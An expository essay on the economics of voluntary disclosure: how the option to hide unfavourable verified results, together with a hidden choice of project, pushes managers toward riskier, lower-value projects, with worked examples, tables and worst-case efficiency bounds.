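# How the prospect of disclosing verified results distorts decisions

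## Verifiable evidence and the meaning of silence

The manager of a firm picks one of several product lines to develop, and investors do not see which. Some months later, a trial may give her results that she could publish. Investors then value the firm based on what she publishes, or on the fact that she publishes nothing. Later still, everyone learns what the line was worth from what it earns.

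Economists have studied the decision to publish results since about 1980, in work on voluntary disclosure. Most of that work assumes that the product's quality is already fixed and the seller only decides whether to reveal it. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2018) adds the earlier decision about what to develop. It shows that when the manager can reveal good results and hide bad ones, she may pick a product line that is worse on average because it is more likely to give her something good to show. The paper calls the manager the agent, the investors the observer, and each product line a project, meaning an option with several possible results and a probability for each.

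Their finding depends on what investors conclude when the manager publishes nothing, and that question has an older theory of its own.

### Proof and talk

Verifiable evidence is proof that its holder can withhold but cannot fake. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a diamond's weight. The seller can state the weight in writing and promise to take the stone back if an independent party finds it lighter. Similarly, a doctor can name her medical school, and others can check it. But if she calls herself the best ulcer doctor in the world, nobody can check, partly because nobody knows what "best" means. Economists call such claims cheap talk.

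A ban on false claims still lets people disclose less than they know. In Grossman's model, the seller of a one-ounce diamond may say that it weighs at least half an ounce, or say nothing about its weight, but she may not say that it weighs two ounces. This restriction does not depend on sellers being honest. If checking is free, a seller can guarantee any true statement at no cost, so buyers treat a statement without a guarantee as if she had said nothing.

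### Unraveling

Suppose a firm's trial can produce four equally likely results, worth 0, 2, 4 or 6 to the firm, and investors know that the manager has the result. If they expected every manager to keep quiet, they would value a silent firm at the average, 3. A manager with a 4 or a 6 would then do better to publish. Once those managers publish, only managers with a 0 or a 2 stay silent, so investors value a silent firm at 1. A manager with a 2 then does better to publish as well. Only a manager with a 0 is left, so investors can infer the result from her silence.

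Grossman illustrates the unraveling argument with boxes that hold anything from no apples to 100. When a seller states that a box holds at least six, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. When she states nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Grossman deliberately picks a hard case, in which the seller is a monopolist whose customers will never deal with her again, and finds that the seller still discloses everything.

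*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves the result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. Whatever data he holds, he could disclose all of it, so any report he chooses instead must leave the buyer with an estimate of quality at least as high as the full data would support. But a buyer who interprets reports correctly does not overestimate quality on average. Since the buyer's estimate is never too low, it must therefore match the full data every time.

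### When silence has an innocent explanation

Milgrom acknowledges that this proof requires the buyer to be able to detect concealment, as though the salesman could prove the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests that one could relax this requirement by making the amount of data random and impossible to check, but he does not pursue the idea.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied the problem in firms. Managers hold information, such as forecasts of annual earnings, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Unraveling implies that they should release it, but often they do not. Later authors took from Dye the explanation that investors are unsure whether the manager has anything to release. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed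 this explanation. Investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether the manager has no information or is withholding bad news, so managers disclose only part of what they know.

The unraveling argument breaks when some managers cannot obtain proof. Suppose there are eight firms and only half of their managers have proof. The four firms without proof have the same results as before, 0, 2, 4 and 6, and so do the four with proof. Managers with proof of a 4 or a 6 publish. The six silent firms are then worth 0, 2, 4, 6, 0 and 2, an average of 2.33, so a manager with proof of a 2 is better off staying silent. The unraveling stops there because some of the firms without proof have high results, which raise the average value of the silent firms.

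How much managers disclose depends on how many of them obtain proof. In this example, once more than two thirds do, the manager with a 2 also publishes and only the 0 stays hidden. Jung and Kwon also describe how investors can tell that a manager withheld a result. If they learn bad news from another source, and she then publishes something less bad than they feared, she must have been holding it back. She publishes it now because the outside news made staying silent worse for her.

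A cost of publishing can have a similar effect. Trial results may help a competitor or need an expensive audit before anyone believes them. In accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, disclosure has a fixed cost, and a manager publishes only if her result is worth at least that much more than silence. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) notes that this threshold rises with the cost. In a later Verrecchia model, the threshold falls when the information is more precise, because withholding precise information does the firm more harm.

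*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines these two obstacles, uncertainty about whether proof exists and the cost of showing it, in a single model, though they had long seemed to belong to rival theories. Each manager faces her own cost of disclosure, which investors do not see. The model reduces to Verrecchia's if every manager has the same cost, and to Dye's if the cost is either zero or infinite, since having no proof amounts to an infinite cost of showing it. The cases in between have some empirical support, because managers' published earnings forecasts include a good deal of bad news, which the older models without random costs would rule out.

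Bertomeu and colleagues also dispute the common claim that a cost of disclosure implies some concealment. Full disclosure can survive if no manager's cost exceeds the value she can prove, because investors treat any silent firm as worthless and every manager would rather pay the cost than be valued at zero. Full disclosure can also return in Dye's setting, where a manager may have no proof, if managers are able to burn money in public. A manager with no proof burns as much as an average firm is worth. Nobody with a bad result gains by copying her, so investors can safely value every other silent firm at zero. But the manager with no proof ends up with nothing after her spending, and it is hard to see why managers would settle on this arrangement, a doubt Bertomeu and colleagues raise themselves.

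### The basic game

Ben-Porath and colleagues build on Dye's version, in which evidence either proves the exact result or does not exist. The agent begins by choosing a project in private from a finite set. With probability q, the evidence probability, it then obtains proof of the result. That chance is the same for every project and every result. An agent with proof shows it or stays silent. The observer sees neither the project nor whether the agent has proof, only what the agent shows, and forms a belief b, which is the result it expects. Finally the true result x becomes public. The agent's payoff is

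αx + (1 − α)b.

The outcome weight α, a number from 0 to 1, is the share of the agent's payoff that depends on the project's true result. The rest depends on the observer's belief.

For a firm, α can be read as the chance that a typical shareholder holds on until the profits come in and receives the true value. With probability 1 − α, the shareholder needs cash and has to sell earlier, at a price that reflects what investors believe. A manager who maximises this payoff is then doing exactly what her shareholders would want, so the distortion arises without the textbook conflict in which a manager serves herself at the owners' expense. The same game fits an entrepreneur who must sell part of an unfinished venture, or a politician who reports on a policy before an election, although a political challenger may also hold evidence, and the basic game leaves challengers out. The game also assumes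 that the payoff is linear in x and b. Ben-Porath and colleagues concede that a nonlinear payoff would introduce further, possibly quite different, trade-offs.

In an equilibrium of this game, the agent chooses the project that is best for it, given what the observer will believe after silence. The agent shows proof when doing so helps and otherwise stays silent. The observer correctly anticipates the project, or the odds if the agent picks at random among several. The observer's belief after silence, written x̂, equals the true average result in the cases where the agent would stay silent.

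When the agent decides whether to disclose, the result x is already fixed, and the agent will receive αx either way. Proof leads to a belief of x and silence to a belief of x̂, so the agent shows its proof if x is at least x̂ and hides it otherwise. This rule is the same for any α below 1. Even an agent that cares a great deal about the true result will hide a bad one, because hiding it doesn't make the result any worse.

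### Working out the belief after silence

Take a product line that pays 0 or 6 with equal chance, and suppose investors correctly expect the manager to develop it. With proof of a 6 she publishes, and with proof of a 0 she does not. Silence can then come about in two ways. With probability 1 − q she has no proof, and the line is worth 3 on average. With probability q/2 she has proof of a 0. The average over both is

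x̂ = [(1 − q) × 3 + (q/2) × 0] / [(1 − q) + q/2] = 6(1 − q)/(2 − q).

At q = 1/2 this comes to 2. When proof hardly ever arrives, x̂ is close to 3, and investors learn almost nothing from silence. As q nears 1, x̂ falls to 0, so unraveling is the limiting case of this more general formula. For any q strictly between 0 and 1, silence lowers investors' estimate, but not all the way to 0.

### Why beliefs are right on average

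Suppose a hundred managers develop this line, with q = 1/2. On average, 25 of them obtain proof of a 6 and publish it, and investors value their firms at 6. The other 75 stay silent, and investors value each of their firms at 2. The total is 150 + 150 = 300, or 3 per firm, which equals the line's average value.

Investors do get individual firms wrong. Among the silent ones are 25 whose line will pay 6 but whose managers cannot prove it, and investors undervalue each of these by 4. They overvalue the other 50, which will pay nothing, by 2 each. The errors come to 100 in each direction and cancel. They cancel at other values of q as well:

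| Evidence probability q | Chance that the manager publishes a 6 | Chance of silence | Belief after silence x̂ | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 2.57 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 2.00 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1.20 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.55 | 3 |

The reason is the one behind Milgrom's proof. When the agent shows a result, the observer's belief matches it exactly. When the agent is silent, the belief is by definition the average result of the silent cases. Put the two groups together and the average belief has to equal the average result. If E stands for an average over everything that might happen, then for any project that the observer correctly expects,

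E(x) = (1 − q)x̂ + q E[max(x, x̂)].

The last term reflects that an agent with proof gets the higher of the true result and the belief after silence. The equation also determines x̂ for projects with many possible results, even though x̂ depends on which results the agent hides, and which results the agent hides depends on x̂. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that only one value can work. If two did, no agent would do worse under the higher one and silent agents would do strictly better, so the average belief would also be higher, which is impossible because both averages must equal E(x).

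The agent's expected payoff is therefore αE(x) + (1 − α)E(x), which equals E(x), the expected result of the project that the observer expects the agent to choose. This holds for any α and q, so the freedom to hide bad results earns the agent nothing on average. Its gain from hiding a 0 is offset by its loss when it has a 6 but no proof. Under Verrecchia's fixed cost, the agent would do worse by the amount it spends on disclosure, whereas in Dye's version an agent with proof can show it for free.

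All of this arithmetic assumes that the agent chooses the project the observer expects. Since the choice is private, x̂ depends on the expected project and does not change if the agent chooses another. Suppose investors expect the line that pays 0 or 6, with q = 1/2, but the manager develops one that is certain to pay 3. Investors will value her firm at 3 if she obtains proof and at 2 if she does not, or 2.5 on average. The two lines have the same expected result, but with x̂ fixed at 2, the riskier one earns her a higher average belief.

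## Why the option to stay silent favours risky projects

The agent can still favour the riskier project even when the safe one is worth more. Ben-Porath and colleagues illustrate this with two projects. Project G pays 4 for certain. Project F, the risky project from before, pays 0 or 6 with equal chance. The agent cares only about the observer's belief, so α = 0, and q lies strictly between 0 and 1.

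G is the first-best project, meaning the available project with the highest expected result. Investors' beliefs are right on average, so a manager earns 4 if they correctly expect her to develop G and 3 if they correctly expect F. She would like to promise them G, but they have no reason to believe her.

### A certain 4 against a gamble

Suppose investors expect G. They value a silent firm at 4, since every firm that develops G is worth 4 and silence only means that the manager has no proof. Now suppose she secretly develops F. With probability 1 − q she has no proof, and investors value her firm at 4. With probability q/2 she has proof of a 0, which she hides, and they still value it at 4. With probability q/2 she has proof of a 6, which she publishes. On average investors value her firm at

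(1 − q) × 4 + (q/2) × 4 + (q/2) × 6 = 4 + q.

The switch can only help her, because she never gets less than 4 and sometimes gets 6. So there is no equilibrium in which investors expect G.

If investors expect F instead, they value a silent firm at x̂ = 6(1 − q)/(2 − q), as before. A manager without proof gets x̂ whichever project she picked, so her choice matters only when she has proof. F then gives her 6 or x̂ with equal chance, an average of 3 + x̂/2, and G gives her 4. F is better if x̂ is above 2, which is true when q is below 1/2. For any q up to 1/2, the only equilibrium is that she develops F and earns 3, three quarters of what G would have earned her. She picks F even if she has proof only once in a hundred times.

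When q is above 1/2, silence is too damaging for F to be a stable choice. If investors expect F, she prefers G, and if they expect G, she prefers F. She therefore picks at random, with odds that keep x̂ at 2, where the two projects are equally good for her. If she picks F with probability p, the average result is 4 − p. The average belief is 2 when she has no proof and 4 when she has it, so overall it is 2(1 − q) + 4q = 2 + 2q. The two averages must match, so p = 2 − 2q, and she earns 2 + 2q.

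To check this, suppose 80 managers face the choice with q = 3/4 and half of them develop F. Of these 40, 15 publish a 6, 15 hide a 0 and 10 have no proof. Of the 40 who develop G, 30 publish a 4 and 10 have no proof. The 35 silent firms are worth 15 × 0 + 10 × 3 + 10 × 4 = 70 in total, or 2 on average, which is what investors believe.

A manager with some stake in the true result has a reason to avoid F, because it is worth 1 less than G on average. If investors expect G and she switches to F, she loses α and gains (1 − α)q. She stays with G if α is at least q/(1 + q), which is 1/5 when q is 1/4 and 1/3 when q is 1/2. The table compares a manager who cares only about what investors believe with one who has an outcome weight of 0.2.

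| Evidence probability q | Chance of F, α = 0 | Average payoff, α = 0 | Chance of F, α = 0.2 | Average payoff, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 3.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 3.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.40 | 3.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 3.50 | 0.27 | 3.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 3.80 | 0.12 | 3.88 |

With α = 0.2, the manager is most likely to gamble when q is 1/2. If proof is rarer, she can't show a 6 often enough to make up for the gamble's lower average result. If it is more common, investors are more suspicious of silence. These figures are for investors who discount silence correctly. F's advantage over G grows with x̂, so the gamble would be more tempting if investors trusted silence too much.

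### The kink in the payoff

The example works because of the shape of the agent's payoff. For any project, the agent's expected payoff is

αE(x) + (1 − α)[(1 − q)x̂ + qE max(x, x̂)].

The agent can't change x̂ by choosing a different project, so it picks the project with the highest average of αx + (1 − α)q max(x, x̂). Below x̂, an extra unit of result adds only α, because the agent would hide the result anyway. Above x̂, an extra unit adds α + (1 − α)q. With α = 0.2 and q = 0.5, these are 0.2 and 0.6, so a gain above x̂ helps the agent three times as much as an equal loss below x̂ hurts it. A payoff that gets steeper in this way is convex, and someone with a convex payoff gains from risk. The agent is otherwise risk-neutral, since its payoff is linear in both the result and the belief, so the convexity comes entirely from its freedom to hide results.

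Guttman and Meng (2021), in *The Effect of Voluntary Disclosure on Investment Inefficiency*, isolate the value of the option to stay silent. An agent with proof gets a belief of max(x, x̂), which is the true result x plus any amount by which x falls short of x̂. The option is therefore worth the average shortfall below x̂. If x̂ is 2, the option is worth 1 with F, which falls short by 2 half the time, and nothing with G, which never falls short. Adding 1 to F's average result of 3 gives 4, the same as G's average, so the manager in the example is indifferent.

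The same quantity gives a precise meaning to "riskier". Write F(x) for the chance that project F's result is x or less. Its average shortfall below a level z is then zF(z) minus the integral of x dF(x) from 0 to z, and integrating by parts turns this into

∫ F(x) dx, taken from 0 to z.

F is riskier than G if the two have the same expected result and F's average shortfall below z is at least as large as G's for every level z. F is strongly riskier if its average shortfall is strictly larger than G's at every level between the lowest and highest possible results.

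Ben-Porath and colleagues' first theorem assumes that only the agent can hold evidence, α is below 1, q is strictly between 0 and 1, and all projects share the same lowest and highest possible results. It shows that if F is strongly riskier than G, the agent never chooses G in any equilibrium, even as part of a random mix.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent sometimes chooses G. Then G must be at least as good for it as F, given x̂:

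αE_G(x) + (1 − α)qE_G max(x, x̂) ≥ αE_F(x) + (1 − α)qE_F max(x, x̂).

The expected results are equal, so the α terms cancel. Since (1 − α)q is positive, we can divide by it, which leaves E_G max(x, x̂) ≥ E_F max(x, x̂). Each side is an expected result plus an average shortfall below x̂, and the expected results cancel again. So we get

∫ G(x) dx ≥ ∫ F(x) dx, both taken from 0 to x̂.

But F is strongly riskier, so its shortfall is strictly larger at every level between the lowest and highest possible results. This completes the contradiction if x̂ lies between those two results, which it must. If x̂ equalled either of them, the earlier equation E(x) = (1 − q)x̂ + qE max(x, x̂) would make the average result equal to it too. That is impossible when every project sometimes gives a result above the lowest and sometimes one below the highest.

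The theorem needs "strongly" because the payoff has only one kink. Compare F with a project that pays 0 half the time and otherwise 5 or 7 with equal chance. The new project is riskier than F, but with q = 1/2 the belief after silence is 2 for both. The agent would publish a 5, 6 or 7, and because 5 and 7 average 6, it has no reason to prefer either project. A slight improvement in one would lead the agent to choose it. In a December 2014 draft, Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that in such cases either the agent never chooses the less risky project, or it could replace that project with the riskier one without changing x̂ or its own payoff.

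The theorem compares projects with equal averages, but it matters most for projects with unequal ones. An agent that strictly prefers the riskier project will still prefer it if its average is slightly lower, so the agent will give up some expected value for more risk. With α = 0, it can gain by switching to a much worse project. The agent can always choose a certain payment in equilibrium only if no other available project has any chance of paying more. Suppose the alternative to a certain 4 is a lottery that pays 5 once in a thousand times and otherwise nothing. The lottery's average is 0.005, but an agent that the observer expects to choose the 4 would still gain by switching, because it could hide the zeros.

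But a large temptation need not cause a large loss. In this case the agent ends up randomizing, and with q = 1/2 it picks the lottery about once in 8,000 times, which lowers its average payoff by about 0.0005. Even this small chance lowers x̂ enough that the lottery no longer tempts the agent. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that for any set of projects with non-negative results, an agent with some chance of having proof and no challenger keeps at least half of the first-best payoff.

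If a manager cares only about investors' belief and they expect G, she gains by switching to F however much she dislikes risk, because F then gives her either 4 or 6. Her dislike of risk matters only once investors expect F, because F can then leave her with an x̂ below 4. For example, if her payoff were the square root of investors' belief, she would no longer choose F every time once q passed about 1/3, rather than 1/2.

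### A riskier project that earns less

F is worse than G by assumption, but Guttman and Meng show how extra risk can itself make a project worse, and how a manager may still choose the riskier project. Their manager picks between two projects with the same average productivity, much as a carmaker might choose between hybrids and electric vehicles. She may learn how productive her project is before deciding how much to invest in it. If she does, she invests the right amount. Otherwise she has to guess, and guessing reduces the project's value more when productivity is more spread out.

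Suppose the safe project's productivity is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 4, and the risky one's anywhere from 0 to 6. Under Guttman and Meng's formulas, a manager who knows the productivity earns 3 on average from either project, while a manager who doesn't earns about 2.97 from the safe one and 2.67 from the risky one. So the risky project is worse on average whenever q, the probability that the manager knows the productivity, is below 1.

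If q = 1/2 and investors expect the risky project, they value a silent firm at about 2.25. The option to stay silent is then worth 0.42 to an informed manager with the risky project, but only about 0.02 with the safe one. She sticks with the risky project as long as her outcome weight is below about 0.57. The pull towards the risky project is much stronger than in the first example, where a weight of 1/3 was enough to keep her on G at the same q. The risky project here gives up only about 0.15 of expected cash flow at q = 1/2, compared with 1 for F.

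The two models also differ in how the evidence probability q affects the choice. In Guttman and Meng's model, a higher q never makes the manager less likely to choose the riskier project. When she chooses between F and G with α = 0, however, she picks F less often as q rises above 1/2. Guttman and Meng's riskier project has a drawback only when the manager lacks information, so a higher q makes the drawback less likely to apply and gives her more chances to hide bad news. F, by contrast, is worth less than G no matter what she learns.

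### Taking the premises away

The distortion depends on four features of the game: the project choice is hidden, the agent controls what it discloses, silence is ambiguous, and the agent cares about the observer's belief. If any one of them is missing, the manager in the founding example can settle on G.

Suppose investors can see which project she develops, so their belief after silence depends on her choice. At q = 1/2, they value a silent firm at 4 if she picked G and at 2 if she picked F. She would still hide a 0 if she had picked F, but investors already allow for that. On average she earns what her project is worth, so she picks G.

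Now hide the project again, but take away her control over disclosure. Investors see the result with probability q, whether it is good or bad. This would happen if, for instance, the law made managers publish any evidence they obtained. Silence no longer depends on the result, and her expected payoff is

αE(x) + (1 − α)[qE(x) + (1 − q)x̂].

Only E(x) varies with her choice, so she picks the project with the highest expected result. If investors expect G and she switches to F, their average belief is 4(1 − q) + 3q = 4 − q. She now loses q by switching, whereas she gained q when she could choose what to show.

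The choice in this benchmark is efficient for any positive α, even if the observer sees very few results. It remains efficient if some projects reveal their results more often than others, as long as the chance of disclosure does not depend on whether the result is good. Suppose the agent mixed between a project worth less than x̂ on average and one worth more. The observer's belief would rise on average when the better project's result came out and fall on average when the worse project's did, so the agent would drop the worse project.

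In their 2014 draft, Ben-Porath and colleagues add that the agent would gain by committing never to disclose. The commitment helps only if the agent has some stake in the true result. If α is 0 and no evidence ever comes out, nothing the agent does affects its payoff, so it has no reason to prefer a good project to a bad one.

When q reaches 1, silence is no longer ambiguous, because everyone knows the manager has proof. She can develop G, publish the 4 and be sure of getting it, so no equilibrium can leave her with less. Silence can also be ambiguous for reasons other than a shortage of proof. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that their theorem also holds under Verrecchia's assumption that publishing has a fixed cost, provided that the cost is small enough.

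If α is 1, the manager cares only about the true result and so picks G. In this example, any α of at least q/(1 + q) is enough for the manager to pick G, so the premise does not have to fail completely.

### Evidence that might be wrong

The model also assumes that evidence is conclusive. Ben-Porath and colleagues raise an objection to this assumption themselves, using an example in which one project pays 2 for certain and another pays 0 or 3 with equal chance. If proof is perfect and α is small, the agent cannot settle on the certain 2, for the same reason it could not settle on the certain 4. If the observer expected it to pick the safe project, the agent would switch to the risky one, then show the result if it was 3 and hide it if it was 0.

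Suppose the evidence is slightly unreliable, so that any signal could come from any true result. An observer who expects the safe project is sure that the result is 2. If the agent shows a signal of 3, the observer attributes it to error and still believes the result is 2. The agent gains nothing by switching, so the safe project is an equilibrium however small the chance of error. The same objection applies to the choice between F and G, because an observer who is certain of a 4 would dismiss an imperfect signal of a 6.

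They reply that the objection depends on the observer's certainty. If every project has the same set of possible results, an observer who expects the safer project still thinks a high result is possible, and a precise enough signal will convince the observer that one occurred. The equilibria with a little noise are then close to those with none. This is one reason to prefer the theorem, which assumes that all projects have the same lowest and highest results, to the founding example, which does not.

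The more surprising a result is, the more precise the signal must be to convince the observer. Suppose the safer project pays 4 in 98% of cases, 0 in 1% and 6 in 1%, and that a wrong signal points to one of the other two results at random. If the signal is wrong once in a thousand times, a signal of 6 raises the observer's estimate of the payoff to about 5.9, almost as much as proof would. If it is wrong one time in ten, the same signal raises the estimate only to about 4.3, because most signals of 6 then come from projects that will pay 4. When the evidence is fairly noisy and the observer strongly expects a safe project, much of the temptation to gamble disappears.

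Noise that affects a project's eventual payoff but not its verified result does not change the analysis, as long as it averages zero. For example, a clinical trial may measure a drug's effect accurately while the drug's eventual profits also depend on unrelated luck. The trial result is still the best estimate of those profits.

### When the agent chooses only the test

In all these examples the agent's choice changes the result itself. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies a seller who can choose only how to test her asset, whose quality she does not know and cannot change. She picks the test in private, and it may not give her a result she can prove. She then shows the result or claims that she has none. One example is a PhD student who submits a paper to a journal before looking for a job. If the journal invites her to revise it, she tells employers.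 If it rejects the paper, she may say nothing, and employers cannot tell whether she submitted it.

DeMarzo and colleagues show that the seller picks the test and disclosure rule that together give the lowest possible price after silence, which they call the minimum principle. Suppose buyers expect test A, but the price after silence would be lower if they knew she was using test B. If they could see her switch to B, she would still earn the asset's average value, because buyers' beliefs are right on average for any test they know about. But they cannot see the switch, so when she stays silent they pay the higher price that goes with A. She therefore gains by switching, and buyers cannot go on expecting A. Only the test with the lowest price after silence gives her no such reason to switch. Unraveling is a special case, in which buyers treat silence as the worst possible news.

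This setting matches a choice among projects with the same expected result. Suppose an asset is worth 0 or 6 with equal chance, and each of two tests gives a provable result half the time. One reveals the exact value, and the other can only confirm the average of 3. The price after silence is 2 if buyers expect the revealing test and 3 if they expect the uninformative one. At either price, the seller does better with the revealing test, which is the riskier project from her point of view.

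But a preference for risk does no harm here, because the asset is worth the same whichever test she takes. It even helps buyers, because sellers choose tests that are more informative and more likely to produce a result. In the founding example, the harm arises because the projects differ in value, and the minimum principle does not hold there. At q = 3/4, the belief after silence would be 1.2 if investors expected F and 4 if they expected G, yet the manager picks G half the time.

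If tests are costly and buyers can see which one a seller takes, she prefers to take none, since no test raises the average price. If buyers can't see her choice, she may pay for a test and still gain nothing on average. Sellers also have no reason to pay for detail about results they would publish anyway, because only the results they hide affect the price buyers pay when a seller stays silent. DeMarzo and colleagues therefore expect simple pass/fail tests to dominate if they are cheaper or more reliable. Sellers who dislike risk choose tests that are easier to pass.

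Hiding the choice can thus lead a manager to pick a worse project, but it can give a seller a reason to pick a better test. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the sender can design its own investigation and pay a third party to certify the findings. In this model, the receiver is always better off when it cannot watch the investigation.

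Secrecy does not have to leave the party with the evidence worse off either. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2026) compare a sender who runs a number of experiments in private and shows only the results it likes with a sender who announces a single experiment in advance and commits to revealing the result. They find that the secretive sender can do just as well if it can always run at least one experiment and the receiver can respond to unexpected disclosures badly enough for the sender to deter it from making them.

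In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a customer buys only if the chance that it is good is at least 3/4. A sender who commits in public can get the customer to buy two thirds of the time. Now suppose the sender works in private, and after each experiment there is an even chance that it can run another. It repeats one experiment as often as it can and shows a favourable result if it gets one. The customer knows that the sender may be hiding failures, so the experiment has to be more demanding. A favourable result from a single run would imply a 5/6 chance that the product is good, which the customer lowers to 3/4 to account for possible hidden failures. The customer again buys two thirds of the time.

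## How much value the distortion can destroy

When the manager chose between F and G, she never lost more than a quarter of what G would have earned her. She can lose more with other projects, so Ben-Porath and colleagues look for the worst case across every possible set of projects. Their worst-case ratio, R, is the lowest share of the first-best payoff that the manager can receive in any equilibrium. If R is 0.75, she always gets at least three quarters of what her best project would earn, and for some sets of projects she gets barely more than that. Computer scientists use a similar measure, the price of anarchy, which is essentially the inverse of R.

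Their second theorem gives the ratio for an agent with no challenger:

R = [α + (1 − α)q] / [α + (1 − α)q(2 − q)].

If the agent cares only about the observer's belief, α is 0 and the formula reduces to 1/(2 − q). This equals 2/3 when q is 1/2, and it falls towards 1/2 as proof becomes rarer.

### Why the agent keeps at least half

The proof is short if α = 0, q is positive and the agent settles on a single project. Let F now stand for whatever project the agent chooses, and G for the first-best project. The agent's choice matters only when it has proof, so F must do at least as well as G in that case:

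E_F max(x, x̂) ≥ E_G max(x, x̂).

The right side is at least E_G(x), because the option to stay silent never lowers what the agent gets. The left side is at most E_F(x) + x̂, because the higher of two non-negative numbers cannot exceed their sum. So

E_F(x) + x̂ ≥ E_G(x).

The agent hides only bad results, so x̂, the expected value of x when the agent discloses nothing, is at most E_F(x). It follows that 2E_F(x) ≥ E_G(x). The agent's payoff, E_F(x), is therefore at least half of the first best, E_G(x).

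A closer look at x̂ gives the full formula. Let S be F's average shortfall below x̂, which is what the option to stay silent is worth to an agent with proof. Because beliefs are right on average,

(1 − q)E_F(x) = (1 − q)x̂ + qS.

The shortfall cannot exceed x̂ itself, so the right side is at least S. The option is therefore worth at most (1 − q)E_F(x). For the agent to stay with F, this option has to make up for G's higher average:

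[α + (1 − α)q] × [E_G(x) − E_F(x)] ≤ (1 − α)qS ≤ (1 − α)q(1 − q)E_F(x).

Rearranging gives E_F(x) ≥ R × E_G(x). Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that the same limit holds when the agent picks at random among several projects.

### A gamble that costs almost half

They also show that no higher guarantee is possible, by constructing an example that comes arbitrarily close to the limit. Suppose F pays 100 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing, so that it is worth 1 on average, and q = 0.1. If 1,000 managers develop F, ten of them have a line worth 100, and on average one of the ten can prove it and publishes. The other 999 firms are worth 900 in total, so investors value each of them at about 0.90.

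A manager with proof gets 100 if F succeeds and 0.90 if it fails, which averages

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.90 = 1.89.

She has no reason to switch to a safe project G unless it pays more than this. If G pays 1.89 for certain, she can keep developing F in equilibrium and earn 1, or 53% of the first best.

In general, if F succeeds with probability p and is worth 1 on average, the manager stays with it as long as G is worth no more than (2 − q − p)/(1 − qp). This bound approaches 2 as p and q both approach 0. When proof is rare, investors barely mark down a silent firm, so x̂ stays close to 1. If success is also rare, a manager with proof almost always has a failure to hide, so the option to stay silent is worth nearly as much to her as the project itself.

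The loss is smaller in the original example because the gamble succeeds half the time. Even with q close to 0, a manager would give up the line that pays 0 or 6 for any certain payment above 4.5, so her choice would yield at least two thirds of the first-best value.

### Why a middling chance of proof is worst

If the agent has no stake in the true result, R rises steadily with q. With some stake, R first falls and then rises:

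| Evidence probability q | R, α = 0 | R, α = 0.04 | R, α = 0.25 | R, α = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

For any positive α, the manager's choice is efficient when q is 0 or 1. If q is 0, investors' belief is x̂ whatever she does, so only her stake in the true result affects her choice, and she picks the best project. If q is 1, investors know that she has proof, and unraveling leaves her nothing to gain from silence. If q is between 0 and 1, she sometimes has a bad result to hide, and investors who see no disclosure allow for the possibility that she has no proof.

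R is lowest when q = √α/(1 + √α). If α = 0.25, this is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. The numerator of the formula is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5, and the denominator is 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 × 5/3 = 0.667, so R is 0.75. A manager with this stake chooses efficiently if she never obtains proof, but if she has a one-in-three chance of obtaining it, her choice can lose up to a quarter of the first-best value. She is guaranteed 90% of the first best only if q is below about 0.04 or above about 0.85.

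With α = 0 this dip disappears, because the true result no longer matters to her when she has no proof. Both the gain from hiding a failure and the loss from a lower average then arise only when she has proof, so making proof rarer shrinks both equally. Rarer proof also makes silence less suspicious, which makes the worst case worse. When q is exactly 0, R drops from about 1/2 to 0, because nothing she does affects her payoff and she may as well pick a worthless project.

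At the worst value of q, the guarantee R equals (1 + √α)/2, where α is the outcome weight. Because of the square root, the first small increases in α help most. Raising α from 0 to 0.01 lifts R from 0.50 to 0.55, and an α of 0.04 lifts it to 0.60. Reaching 0.90 requires an α of 0.64.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The guarantee of one half depends on results never falling below zero. Suppose that developing any line in the last example also costs 1.5. Every result falls by 1.5, and so does every belief, so the manager's choice stays the same. But she now loses 0.5 on average, when G would have earned her 0.39. If the lowest possible result is m, the general limit is

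payoff ≥ R × first best + (1 − R) × m.

The agent keeps a share R of the distance between the worst possible result, m, and the first best. If m is very negative, as with a drug that might injure patients, the loss can be many times larger than the first best. The guaranteed share can also fall below one half if some projects yield proof more often than others, or if a challenger is much more likely than the agent to have evidence.

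R is also a poor guide to the typical loss. In the founding example with α = 0.2 and q = 1/2, the manager earns 3.60 out of a possible 4, or 90%, although R is only 0.75. With q = 0.1 she loses nothing, and R is about 0.80. The loss comes close to the limit only if the gamble is a long shot and the safe project is worth a little less than twice as much as the gamble. In the example with the one-in-a-hundred gamble, if G paid 3, she would mix the two projects and earn about 2.12, or 71% of the first best. If G paid 10, she would earn about 9.18, or 92%.

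R always rises with α, but the agent's payoff from a given set of projects may not. Ben-Porath and colleagues construct an example with three projects, using figures that correspond to q = 1/2:

| Project | High result | Low result | Chance of high result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 964 | 532 | 1/2 | 748 |
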